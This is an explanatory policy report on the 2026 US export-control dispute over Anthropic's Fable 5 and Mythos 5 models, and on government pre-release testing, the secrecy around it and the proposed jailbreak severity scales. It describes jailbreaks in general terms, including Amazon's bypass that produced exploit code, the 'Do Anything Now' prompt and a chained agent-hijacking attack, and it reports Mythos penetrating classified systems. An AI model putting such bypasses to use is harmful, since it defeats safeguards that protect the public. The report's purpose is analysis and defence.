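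Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, was the most senior official to discuss the order under questioning, when he appeared before a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. He did not produce an evaluation. His answer is hard to reconcile with the report that the department's testing before launch had raised no significant concerns, unless CAISI found something new in the three days between the release and the letter, or the decisive evaluation came from somewhere else.

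## How the June dispute was settled by joint testing

The meetings of 15 June left it unclear whether Anthropic had to block one technique or every possible jailbreak. Anthropic trained a classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, CAISI tested it, and on 30 June the Commerce Department accepted this narrower fix and lifted the controls. Most of what the public knows about the order and the testing comes from Anthropic.

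### Two weeks of tests

If Anthropic's account of its two-week review with the government and Amazon is right, the two sides had something close to a shared record for the first time since the order.

Eight other models reproduced the exploit demonstration. Five were Anthropic's, two were OpenAI's, and one, Kimi K2.7, came from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic called these runs "our testing" and did not say whether CAISI or Amazon had repeated them. Its central claim, that the bypass added no real capability, may therefore still rest on Anthropic's measurements alone.

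Anthropic also did not say whether the other models' safeguards were on. If GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit only with its safeguards removed, an attacker with an ordinary account could not have got it from the model, and the comparison would be much weaker evidence.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, it says, the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. The second claim matters because attackers can try repeatedly. If 1% of attempts got through and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are probably not independent, and a hundred of them might well alert Anthropic's monitors. The figure also covers only "the specific technique", so it doesn't show how the classifier handles variations that Amazon did not try.

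When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This is slightly odd, since Opus 4.8 is one of the eight models that reproduced the exploit. Presumably Opus 4.8 has safeguards that would prevent it from doing so again, or Anthropic considers the task harmless at that level. Either way, the block protects the public only if Opus 4.8 refuses or is unable to do something that Fable 5 would have done.

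Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer who writes as paddo (2026) recalled that users in July thought Fable 5 had come back "dumber", until an outside benchmarking firm showed within a day that a classifier was diverting the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported a similar loss in September, when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which again share one underlying model. According to paddo, Anthropic's results showed Fable 5.1 scoring 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks.

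Anyone with an account could run a benchmark to measure how much worse the new classifier made the product, but outsiders could not measure its benefit this way because they did not have Amazon's technique. If Anthropic was right about capability gain, the classifier prevented something an attacker could do elsewhere, whereas if officials were right, it closed a real gap. Anthropic and the officials could settle the dispute without agreeing on this.

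### CAISI's verdict

Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the company's old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also attributed the verdict to Anthropic, but said CAISI's researchers had "described" the new safeguards in those words. This wording makes the company's paraphrase look like a quotation from the agency, and it leaves out the old safeguards. Neither account cites a publication by CAISI.

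Anthropic probably did not invent CAISI's verdict of "extraordinarily strong", because it had just settled a damaging dispute with CAISI's parent department, which could have contradicted it the same day. But a company can report an agency's opinion accurately and still leave out the reservations. The verdict is also hard to check, because a reader would need to know how long CAISI's staff spent on the attacks, what access they had, which attacks succeeded, and whether they compared Fable 5 with other models.

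The praise for the *old* safeguards is the most surprising part, because the government had found them so alarming on 12 June. CAISI may have meant that they were strong overall but had one gap. Its view may have changed after more tests, or the order may have been based mainly on something else, such as the suspected Chinese access to Mythos. In July, Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that analysing the risk was CAISI's job, so CAISI's findings, with dates, would help establish whether the evidence changed in June or only the decision did.

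Outsiders can check the general claim in at least one other way. In July FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models' defences, published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to break them. Its testers found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000. For Grok 4.5, the weakest of the four models tested, an attack that worked in every domain they tried cost $58. These results support the claim that Fable 5's safeguards were strong by industry standards, but have little bearing on Amazon's finding, which Anthropic always described as narrow.

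### The return of the models, and the promises

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, which Infosecurity Magazine described as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, the day after the controls ended.

Mythos 5 returned sooner, despite having fewer safeguards, because its protection lies mainly in who may use it. Restricting access to a short list of American infrastructure operators addressed the worry about foreign access, whatever happened to the classifier. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign partners.

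Anthropic published four commitments to the government:

- For models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, it will give chosen agencies early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with their testers.
- When it learns of significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, it will investigate quickly, notify officials, and hand over the new safeguards for independent testing. It will also share its threat reports before publication.
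- It will set up teams for joint research on government priorities and supply computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and its competitors towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the industry.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the bargain more briefly. He said that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The two lists are compatible, but they give different impressions of what the order achieved. In Lutnick's version, the company made concessions to get its licence requirement removed, while Anthropic said that its commitments partly reflected work it was already doing, after nearly two years of testing with US agencies.

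The promise of early access to safeguards is probably the most useful, because it would let officials find a bypass like Amazon's before the public has the model. But it is rather loose, since Anthropic did not say how early the access would come or how much computing power it would supply, and the published terms let the company decide which models advance the frontier and which jailbreaks are significant. The terms include no penalty for falling short and don't require either side to publish the test results.

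### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic also concluded from the June dispute that companies and governments had no agreed way to measure how severe a jailbreak is. Software security has had one for about twenty years, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. In early July Anthropic published a draft of a similar scale for attacks on AI safeguards, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It wrote the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders access to Mythos.

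The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a level.

Scoring starts with capability gain. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or a large speed-up for experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. An unreliable jailbreak scores lower because the attacker still needs expertise to sort good answers from bad ones. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however easy the technique is to use.

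Breadth is the number of targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites the early ChatGPT prompt "Do Anything Now" as a very broad jailbreak, since users could attach it to almost any forbidden question and get an answer. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily the attacker could get hold of the technique.

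The total sets a minimum. Assessors may raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, for instance when a narrow jailbreak reveals a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it. This is a sensible precaution against a company that wants to play down a bad result, but it doesn't cover the step where doing so would be easiest. The company can argue that the capability gain is zero, which would stop the scoring before there is a total. The draft also doesn't say clearly whether an assessor can raise a finding after that happens.

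*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples, one from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a textbook SQL injection, an old method of inserting database commands through a web form, is CJS-0 because common tutorials already teach that method.

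A third example concerns Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, and rates the jailbreak as serious. A jailbreak that led a model to the same flaw today would score zero because every scanner now detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, and only the tools available to everyone else have changed.

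### Scoring Amazon's finding

Based on the facts Anthropic reports, the jailbreak that led the US government to take two models offline in June rates CJS-0, the lowest category in Anthropic's proposed standard. The comparison runs found no capability gain, so the assessment ends there.

That result depends on what counts as a tool the attacker already has. The table shows how the finding might score if an assessor continued past the first axis.

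| Axis | Low score | High score | The June finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools give the same result | Expert-level output with severe consequences | Zero if other AI models count as existing tools; possibly higher if they don't |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack | Above zero, since it exposed several vulnerabilities |
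| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second attempt | Hard to judge without the report; Moussouris said the researchers did part of the work themselves |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or nearly so | Zero for confidentiality, but Amazon found it within two days |

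Suppose the assessor compared Fable 5 only with conventional tools, such as scanners that search code for known patterns. According to Moussouris, the test material was partly public code with known vulnerabilities and partly new code with planted flaws. Scanners would find many of the known vulnerabilities, so Fable 5's advantage there would still be close to zero. If they missed some of the planted flaws, as they might, Fable 5 would have a real advantage, and the assessor would move on to the other three axes.

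An assessor could also count other AI models, but only in the form available to the public, with their safeguards on. The score would then depend on how GPT-5.5 and the other models behaved under those conditions, which Anthropic has not said. Including a model that anyone can download and run privately would tend to bring the score back down, because its developer can't withdraw it or block requests.

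Anthropic has a good reason for counting other models, since an attacker can switch to them. The company also did not invent this way of measuring danger. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that evaluators should ask how a model changes a credible route to harm. It likens this to the approach in guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that houses CAISI.

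If several companies' models improve at a similar pace, each company can cite the others' models to score a jailbreak of its own at zero. Two years later, all their models may be far more dangerous, even though no jailbreak ever showed much capability gain over what was already on the market. The comparison set in June included Opus 4.8, so Anthropic's own earlier release helped lower the score for a jailbreak of its next model. Comparing a model with others on the market is a reasonable way to decide whether to withdraw it on a particular day, but a poor way to decide how much danger to accept overall.

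The same July document gives an official some grounds for disagreeing with Anthropic about the exploit. It classes cybersecurity requests as prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use or benign. Developing exploits is high-risk, and Anthropic says that Fable 5 should block it. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find is low-risk. An official could therefore cite Anthropic's own categories to call Amazon's exploit code a failure of an important safeguard, even though it would merit no more than a note on Anthropic's severity scale.

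### Criticism and a later version

The June dispute shows a weakness in the discoverability axis. A technique can score zero because the person who reported it keeps it confidential, even if another team could find it in an afternoon. Amazon needed at most two days to find its technique, but an assessor who relied on Amazon to keep it confidential would give that no weight. Anthropic allows a full score for anything "so easy to find that it might as well be public", so a cautious assessor could avoid the problem, but two assessors might easily score the same technique differently.

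Anthropic said that it would use the scale to decide how quickly to respond to new jailbreaks, with immediate action on the worst, and it opened a programme on the platform HackerOne for researchers to submit them. The developer therefore scores reports about its own product. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, which Gleave wrote with others, criticises this arrangement. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which has better contacts at the leading developers than most researchers do. Even so, the paper says, the companies dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it, and don't guarantee that they will act at all. It also says that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak.

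A published scale would help such a researcher somewhat, because the company would have to say which axis it disputes. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* similarly argues from experience with software that, because nobody will fully solve jailbreaks, organisations need a standard measure of severity to decide what to deal with first.

The choice of axes can greatly affect how a jailbreak is rated. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, an older scheme from a programme that collects reports of AI flaws, treats a jailbreak that works on ten models as much more dangerous than one that works on a single model. On Anthropic's scale, a technique that worked on every leading model could score lower if the assessor counted each jailbroken model as an existing alternative to the others. Anthropic presumably wouldn't want that result, so the scale needs a rule that a tool available only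 through the same jailbreak doesn't count as an alternative.

By November the work had moved to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported on 10 November that the Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's axes. The move added OpenAI, which Anthropic had not named among its drafting partners in June, so the proposal has a better chance of becoming a common standard. Even if developers agree on a standard, a government might not accept their choice of comparison models during a dispute.

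### Testing before release since 2024

Joint testing predated June 2026. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, and the institute was to test the models and suggest improvements.

Britain's institute had started earlier, and its first results show that the public can learn little from a published test. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) noted in *HELM Safety* that the institute had reported on five language models without naming them. Anonymity may have made companies more willing to cooperate, but it kept customers from connecting a bad result to a product. Kaiyom and colleagues also complained that other researchers could not corroborate the results of private evaluators who had tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models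 before release.

The two governments were more open in November 2024, when they published a joint report on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They named the model and compared it with others, and the US testers said they had got past its built-in safeguards in most cases. The model had been on sale for four weeks and remained so. Nobody treated the finding as an emergency, largely because a model of that generation could do much less harm. A report on OpenAI's o1 followed in December.

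By 2025 testers were getting much deeper access. In September of that year, Anthropic said it had given CAISI and UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with the protections removed. This access lets testers study each layer of protection separately and see what the model would do if every layer failed, which they cannot do through an ordinary account. Attacks by the two organizations led Anthropic to change the design of its safeguards.

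OpenAI's own account, published the same month, shows how testing can settle a technical disagreement. CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. At first the flaws looked unusable because of OpenAI's other protections. CAISI then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent to produce an attack that worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A working attack is hard to dismiss, at least when both sides can run it. But the public learned of these tests from the companies, which disclosed them after making repairs and chose what to include.

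UK AISI, a government tester, published its own report on an incident that occurred while it was testing Mythos 5 in 2026, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges. Readers could therefore learn of the incident from the tester as well as from the developer.

None of this produced an agreed procedure for handling serious disagreements. Under the 2024 agreements, the testers could advise, and the developer decided what to do. In June 2026, officials who were not satisfied with the developer's answer issued an export control order. They had no intermediate step, such as temporarily limiting the disputed feature while both sides ran the same tests on the same models within a fixed time. Anthropic's commitments give officials earlier access and faster warnings but don't add such a step. If CAISI's testers find a bypass before the next release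 and Anthropic scores it at zero, the company can still release the model, and the government can still order it offline.

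## US model testing kept from the public

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up pre-release government reviews of the most capable AI models. Developers and officials show each other a good deal in these reviews, whereas the company and the government kept evidence from each other in the June dispute. The two parties may well have a shared record, but hardly anyone else sees any of it, so customers, legislators and rival companies have to take its contents on trust.

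### The executive order

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order by Trump, concerns "covered frontier models", but developers cannot tell from its text whether their own models are covered. In it, Trump told agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold above which a model counts as covered. The director of the NSA decides which models cross that threshold. The definition does not include dangers outside cybersecurity, such as help with biological weapons.

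A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", outside organisations that get it early, mainly to protect critical infrastructure. Developers and officials choose the partners together. All of this is voluntary, and the order does not authorise agencies to require a licence before release.

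The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, although its testing body, CAISI, had far more experience examining companies' models. A month earlier, CAISI had announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

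Even the developer may not see all the evidence. Agencies share their assessments "as appropriate", so the NSA could tell a company that its model had crossed the threshold without showing the company the test tasks. A company that disagreed could not rerun the test, and the order creates no right it could enforce in court.

### How the framework took shape

The agencies had 60 days to write the rules for these reviews, known to officials as the voluntary framework, but they started reviewing models without waiting for them. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, as Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called such case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy".

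It was also unclear who was in charge. In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*.

Meta was not on CAISI's list of partners in May. On 24 June, Moon (2026) reported in *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* that the government had asked Meta for its models. The public does not know how hard officials pressed or whether Meta handed anything over that month. The request became known less than two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's products off the market, which Meta would have had in mind even if nobody mentioned it.

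On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went over the framework with staff from those three companies and from Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, though it isn't clear whether they signed anything.

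Officials also told the companies that the government would not publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participants would get the details, so allied governments would not know them either. Semafor reported that officials still planned a public event to promote the framework.

Some of the contents leaked within a day. People briefed on the meetings told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define either of the last two conditions. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access. Officials from several agencies take part and want to test versions as close to release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model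 shows officials what the public will get, but leaves the developer at most a month to fix a serious flaw without delaying the launch.

The framework does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. Nolan pointed out that this leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Smaller American developers complain that customers may come to prefer closed models because the government appears to have approved them. Officials told the industry that they might add open models later, according to Elizabeth Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) in The Daily Signal.

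### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates over executive power, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. This law entitles anyone to government records unless an exemption applies. The group also requested the names of the participants, the criteria for choosing trusted partners, and the legal basis for the programme. It sued on 1 September.

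In its *Complaint* (2026), Protect Democracy said it wanted the rules of the process, not the classified benchmark or threshold. It relied on the White House official who had announced the framework in August. The official had declined to describe the framework's contents, reportedly saying that the government would not "broadcast" things to everyone merely because they were unclassified.

Protect Democracy also argued that the records would soon lose their value, because developers release new models every few weeks. It said legislators should know how the government's GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse worked before they renewed the legal protections it depended on. The clearinghouse had opened in July to collect reports of software flaws. A 2015 law protects companies from liability when they share such information, but those protections were about to expire.

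In the first release, in mid-September, the White House science office handed over 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) showed that officials had blacked out nearly everything except the names of a few people involved. On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the clearinghouse's terms for AI companies, the documents naming trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes.

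On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* presented the refusal as coming despite the September agreement. But the agreement may have required the government only to search for the records and respond, in which case withholding all of them would not have broken it.

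The office did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) gives the details from that list:

| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; the 2015 information-sharing law; internal deliberations and legal advice |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
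| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The office wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because the national security exemption covers only properly classified information. The official may have been imprecise, or the government may have classified the framework later. A judge could also ask how officials came to discuss a classified document with company staff on 4 August, though everyone present may have had a security clearance.

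The exemption for internal deliberations is also a doubtful basis for withholding the framework. It protects drafts and advice so that officials can speak candidly before they decide, but the White House had said the framework was complete. The exemption fits the May draft much better. Mitchell reported in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) that Trump had put off signing a broader version of the order on 21 May because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Officials were therefore probably still arguing over the text three days later.

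Protect Democracy said Congress needed the records to decide whether to renew the 2015 law, and the government later cited the same law as a reason to withhold them.

The list includes details about the programme that officials had not volunteered. The framework is only seven pages long, which is consistent with some companies' complaints that they got little guidance. The partner emails run from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was clearing organisations for early access more than a month before it finished the rules. The first date is a day before Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations, though the list does not name any model. The government also said that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers propose customers and officials approve them.

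No document on the list sets out the clearinghouse's terms for companies. Either no such terms exist in writing, or the search missed them.

A judge may require better reasons from the government. In September 2025 a judge in the same federal court held that an intelligence office's "conclusory statements" could not justify withholding records under either the national security exemption or the exemption for records protected by other secrecy laws, according to a Justice Department summary (2025). But judges usually defer to agencies that explain a security risk in reasonable detail. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's grounds by 6 November, and none appears to have become public since. As of early December 2026, the framework is unpublished and the lawsuit is apparently unresolved.

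### A classified test in a public hearing

Secret findings sometimes become public through a brief remark. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Banking Committee hearing that an AI tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed this account to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA.

On 23 June an unnamed US official told the Associated Press about the tests. The claim in the agency's headline, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, is weaker than Warner's, because a model can find a vulnerability without using it to break in. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to the Associated Press.

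Listeners can reasonably conclude that the government tested a version of Mythos on classified systems and that the results alarmed at least one person who heard about them. Warner named his source, who could have corrected him, and the official's account is consistent with his. But the official may have been describing the same test or reacting to Warner's remark, so the two accounts can't be counted as independent findings.

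The NSA's refusal to comment is almost no evidence for or against Warner's account, because an agency that never discusses its secret tests would have refused whether the account was exact, exaggerated or wrong. Anthropic's refusal is not much more informative, since the company may have promised the government to keep the results confidential.

The missing details could greatly change how worrying the result is. Warner's sentence would fit either of two hypothetical tests. In the first, the testers chose 12 systems, gave Mythos an ordinary employee's login on each, and watched it reach restricted files on 11 of them. A skilled human team might have managed the same in a few weeks. In the second, Mythos started outside 300 systems with no login and got into 280, which would be a national emergency.

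The difference matters particularly for classified systems, because governments normally keep them off the public internet. An outside attacker would first have to get onto the network, a step that a test begun inside would have skipped. Warner also did not explain how much human experts helped the model, whether it worked on the live systems or copies, or how many of the flaws the government already knew about.

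He gave no comparison with other models either, so his remark is of little use for judging capability gain. It also doesn't bear directly on Amazon's bypass of Fable 5, which officials were discussing with Amazon that same day, because that dispute was about how much of Mythos's ability the bypass had made available to the public. Officials who knew of the NSA's results may have been more easily alarmed, but none has said publicly that those results influenced the June order.

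The remark could equally support using Mythos more, because a government that finds the holes in its own systems can repair them before an enemy gets in. The NSA had kept working with Anthropic even after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved in March to remove the company from military work, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). Supporters and opponents of restrictions can both quote Warner, and neither side can refute the other without the test report.

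### What secrecy protects

The case for secrecy is strongest for the content of the tests. A report on how Mythos got into classified systems would show attackers how to do the same until the government had fixed every flaw it described. A published benchmark would show foreign intelligence services which attacks American officials think a model can carry out, and developers could train their models on its questions.

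Companies also have reason to share more in private. A developer that expects its rivals to read everything it gives the government will hand over as little as it can, withholding information such as customer lists. The 28 partner records suggest that developers did supply such lists, though nobody can tell how much they would have shared under more open rules.

Mitchell reported that defenders of the decision cited national security and the fact that the document was still changing. Neither reason does much to justify hiding the framework itself. The second is weak because agencies often publish rules and revise them later. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told her that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to "hide how the program works".

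A column in Semafor suggested a less sinister explanation, that the government has little to hide because it hasn't yet worked out how to test these models. Seven pages with undefined terms would fit that explanation. But if the reviews are that rudimentary, customers who assume an approved model has passed serious tests are wrong, and secrecy keeps them from finding out.

### Favours and punishments nobody can see

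Officials who run closed reviews can help or hurt individual companies. They can finish one developer's review in a week and take the full 30 days for another's, a delay that matters when competitors release models every few weeks. They can apply the term "state-of-the-art" more strictly to one company than to another. They also help decide which banks, utilities and security firms get a powerful model before their competitors do.

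A company could in theory refuse to take part, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Semafor that the result was a "de facto licensing regime". He has a point, because after June every developer knew that the government could restrict a model through export controls, whatever the executive order said about licences.

The worry about punishment has some basis. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had engaged in "unlawful retaliation" when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). Allen had no ruling on the framework to cite, but gave the administration's treatment of AI companies as a reason not to trust it with secret reviews (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

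The Pentagon case concerned a different decision, and there is no public evidence that officials have used the framework to punish anyone. But Anthropic could go to court partly because it knew what the Pentagon had done. A company that suspected officials of deliberately delaying its review would have much less evidence to show a judge, because it could not compare its treatment with its rivals'. It might also hesitate to complain about the people who would review its next model, and a company that benefited from special treatment would have no reason to complain.

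Because the testing is secret, the lack of known abuses is less reassuring than it would be in an open system. Some legislators want to move the work elsewhere. Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, has argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where people could see and question it, according to Nolan. The administration has since made some arrangements public, but it has kept the framework secret. In late September, six companies, including Meta, signed an accord on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

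### What officials could safely publish

The government could describe its methods without revealing test questions. For each kind of test, it could state whether the model had source code, a login or internet access, whether its safeguards were on, how much humans helped, and what counted as success. An attacker would learn little from this, but another laboratory could judge whether the test was sensible.

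The threshold for a covered model is harder to make public because Trump's order classifies it. Secrecy could keep developers from training a model to score just below the threshold, but officials may already share it with them, so hiding it from the public gives limited protection. The government could keep the exact score secret and publish a description of what a model at that level can do, such as break into a well-defended network without expert help.

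Summary figures would be the easiest information to release. Officials could report how many models they had reviewed, how many were classed as covered, how long the reviews took, and how many trusted partners came from each industry. But so few companies build such models that the figures might reveal which one had an unreleased product under review. Officials could largely avoid this by publishing the figures after the models had been released.

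A record of outcomes for individual models would do most to expose favouritism. Suppose it showed that one company's last five reviews had taken eight days on average and another's had taken 28. This would not prove bias, because the second company's models might have been more dangerous, but Congress could ask the officials in charge to explain the difference. The officials would know in advance that they might be asked.

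The NSA could treat its Mythos tests the same way after repairing the flaws. It could publish how many systems it tested, what access the model started with, how many systems the model got into, and how a human team or another model did on the same task. None of this would identify a system or a flaw, and an attacker would learn little beyond what Warner had already told the hearing.

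## Secret evidence before courts and legislators

Officials who keep their evidence from the public may still have to show some of it to a judge. A company that challenges a national security decision in an American court can often see and answer the government's unclassified evidence, but it has no general right to see the classified evidence. The judge may then have to decide how far to trust evidence that only the government's side has seen. Legislators face a similar decision when officials brief them in private and ask for their votes.

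### A wind farm near a naval range

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. In 2012 it objected after Ralls, a Delaware company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon in and around airspace that the Navy used for training. President Barack Obama blocked the purchase on 28 September, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2014) recounts. Ralls had seen none of the evidence. According to another firm, Morgan Lewis, the government at the time had no duty to share even unclassified information about its reasons, and typically shared none.

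Ralls sued and won in July 2014 in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014), Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson accepted that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's decision itself, but held that they could still review whether the procedure was fair. Because the order took property from Ralls, the government had to give the company notice, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond.

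The court gave Ralls less than it wanted. Ralls got no access to classified material, and the court did not rule that the purchase should stand. If the only concern in officials' unclassified file was that the turbines were too close to the range, Ralls could offer to move them, but if the real worry was a secret radar, it would have to guess how far. Ralls settled with the government in 2015 and did not keep the wind farms.

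### Using evidence the company may not see

Courts have several ways of handling the classified part of the evidence, and a hypothetical case shows how they differ. Suppose an agency restricts an AI model because an informant in a hostile hacking group reported that the group can bypass the model's safeguards.

The agency may show the informant's report to the judge alone. This protects the informant well, and the judge can check that the report exists, that it predates the restriction and that officials have described it fairly. But the judge hears only the agency's side. If the group's technique works just as well on four rival models, the capability gain is close to zero, and no one present has a reason to tell the judge.

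Cleared counsel are lawyers with security clearances who may read the secret evidence and argue about it for the company, but may not tell the company what they have read. Such a lawyer could point out that the informant has been wrong before, or that the report concerns an older model. In Britain's version of this system, "special advocates" who have read the secret material generally need permission to talk to the person they represent. The restriction does the most harm in technical disputes, because the company's engineers are the ones who could judge whether the technique works. The government could clear a few engineers too, but they would then know about a hole in the safeguards and be unable to tell the colleagues who have to fix it.

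Officials can write an unclassified summary of the evidence that omits details that would expose a source. The company's engineers can then read the case against them, and the company can respond openly. The summary helps more when it is specific. The company cannot test a claim like "Reliable reporting indicates that hostile actors can defeat the safeguards." It can test "The group disguises its requests as code translation," although the group may also learn from that detail that someone has informed on it. Officials with weak evidence have a reason to keep the summary vague, so it is more credible if a judge has compared it with the original evidence.

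Officials sometimes rely on secret evidence without offering the other side a summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see it. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the US Treasury should have tried one of these measures when it froze the assets of an Islamic charity in Oregon partly on classified evidence.

### The briefing before the TikTok vote

Members of Congress can question the officials who present secret evidence to them, but the company concerned is not there to respond. On 7 March 2024 the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a closed briefing with intelligence and law enforcement officials about TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The committee then voted 50–0 for a bill that would bar TikTok from American app stores unless ByteDance sold the app's US business. The full House passed the bill 352–65 six days later.

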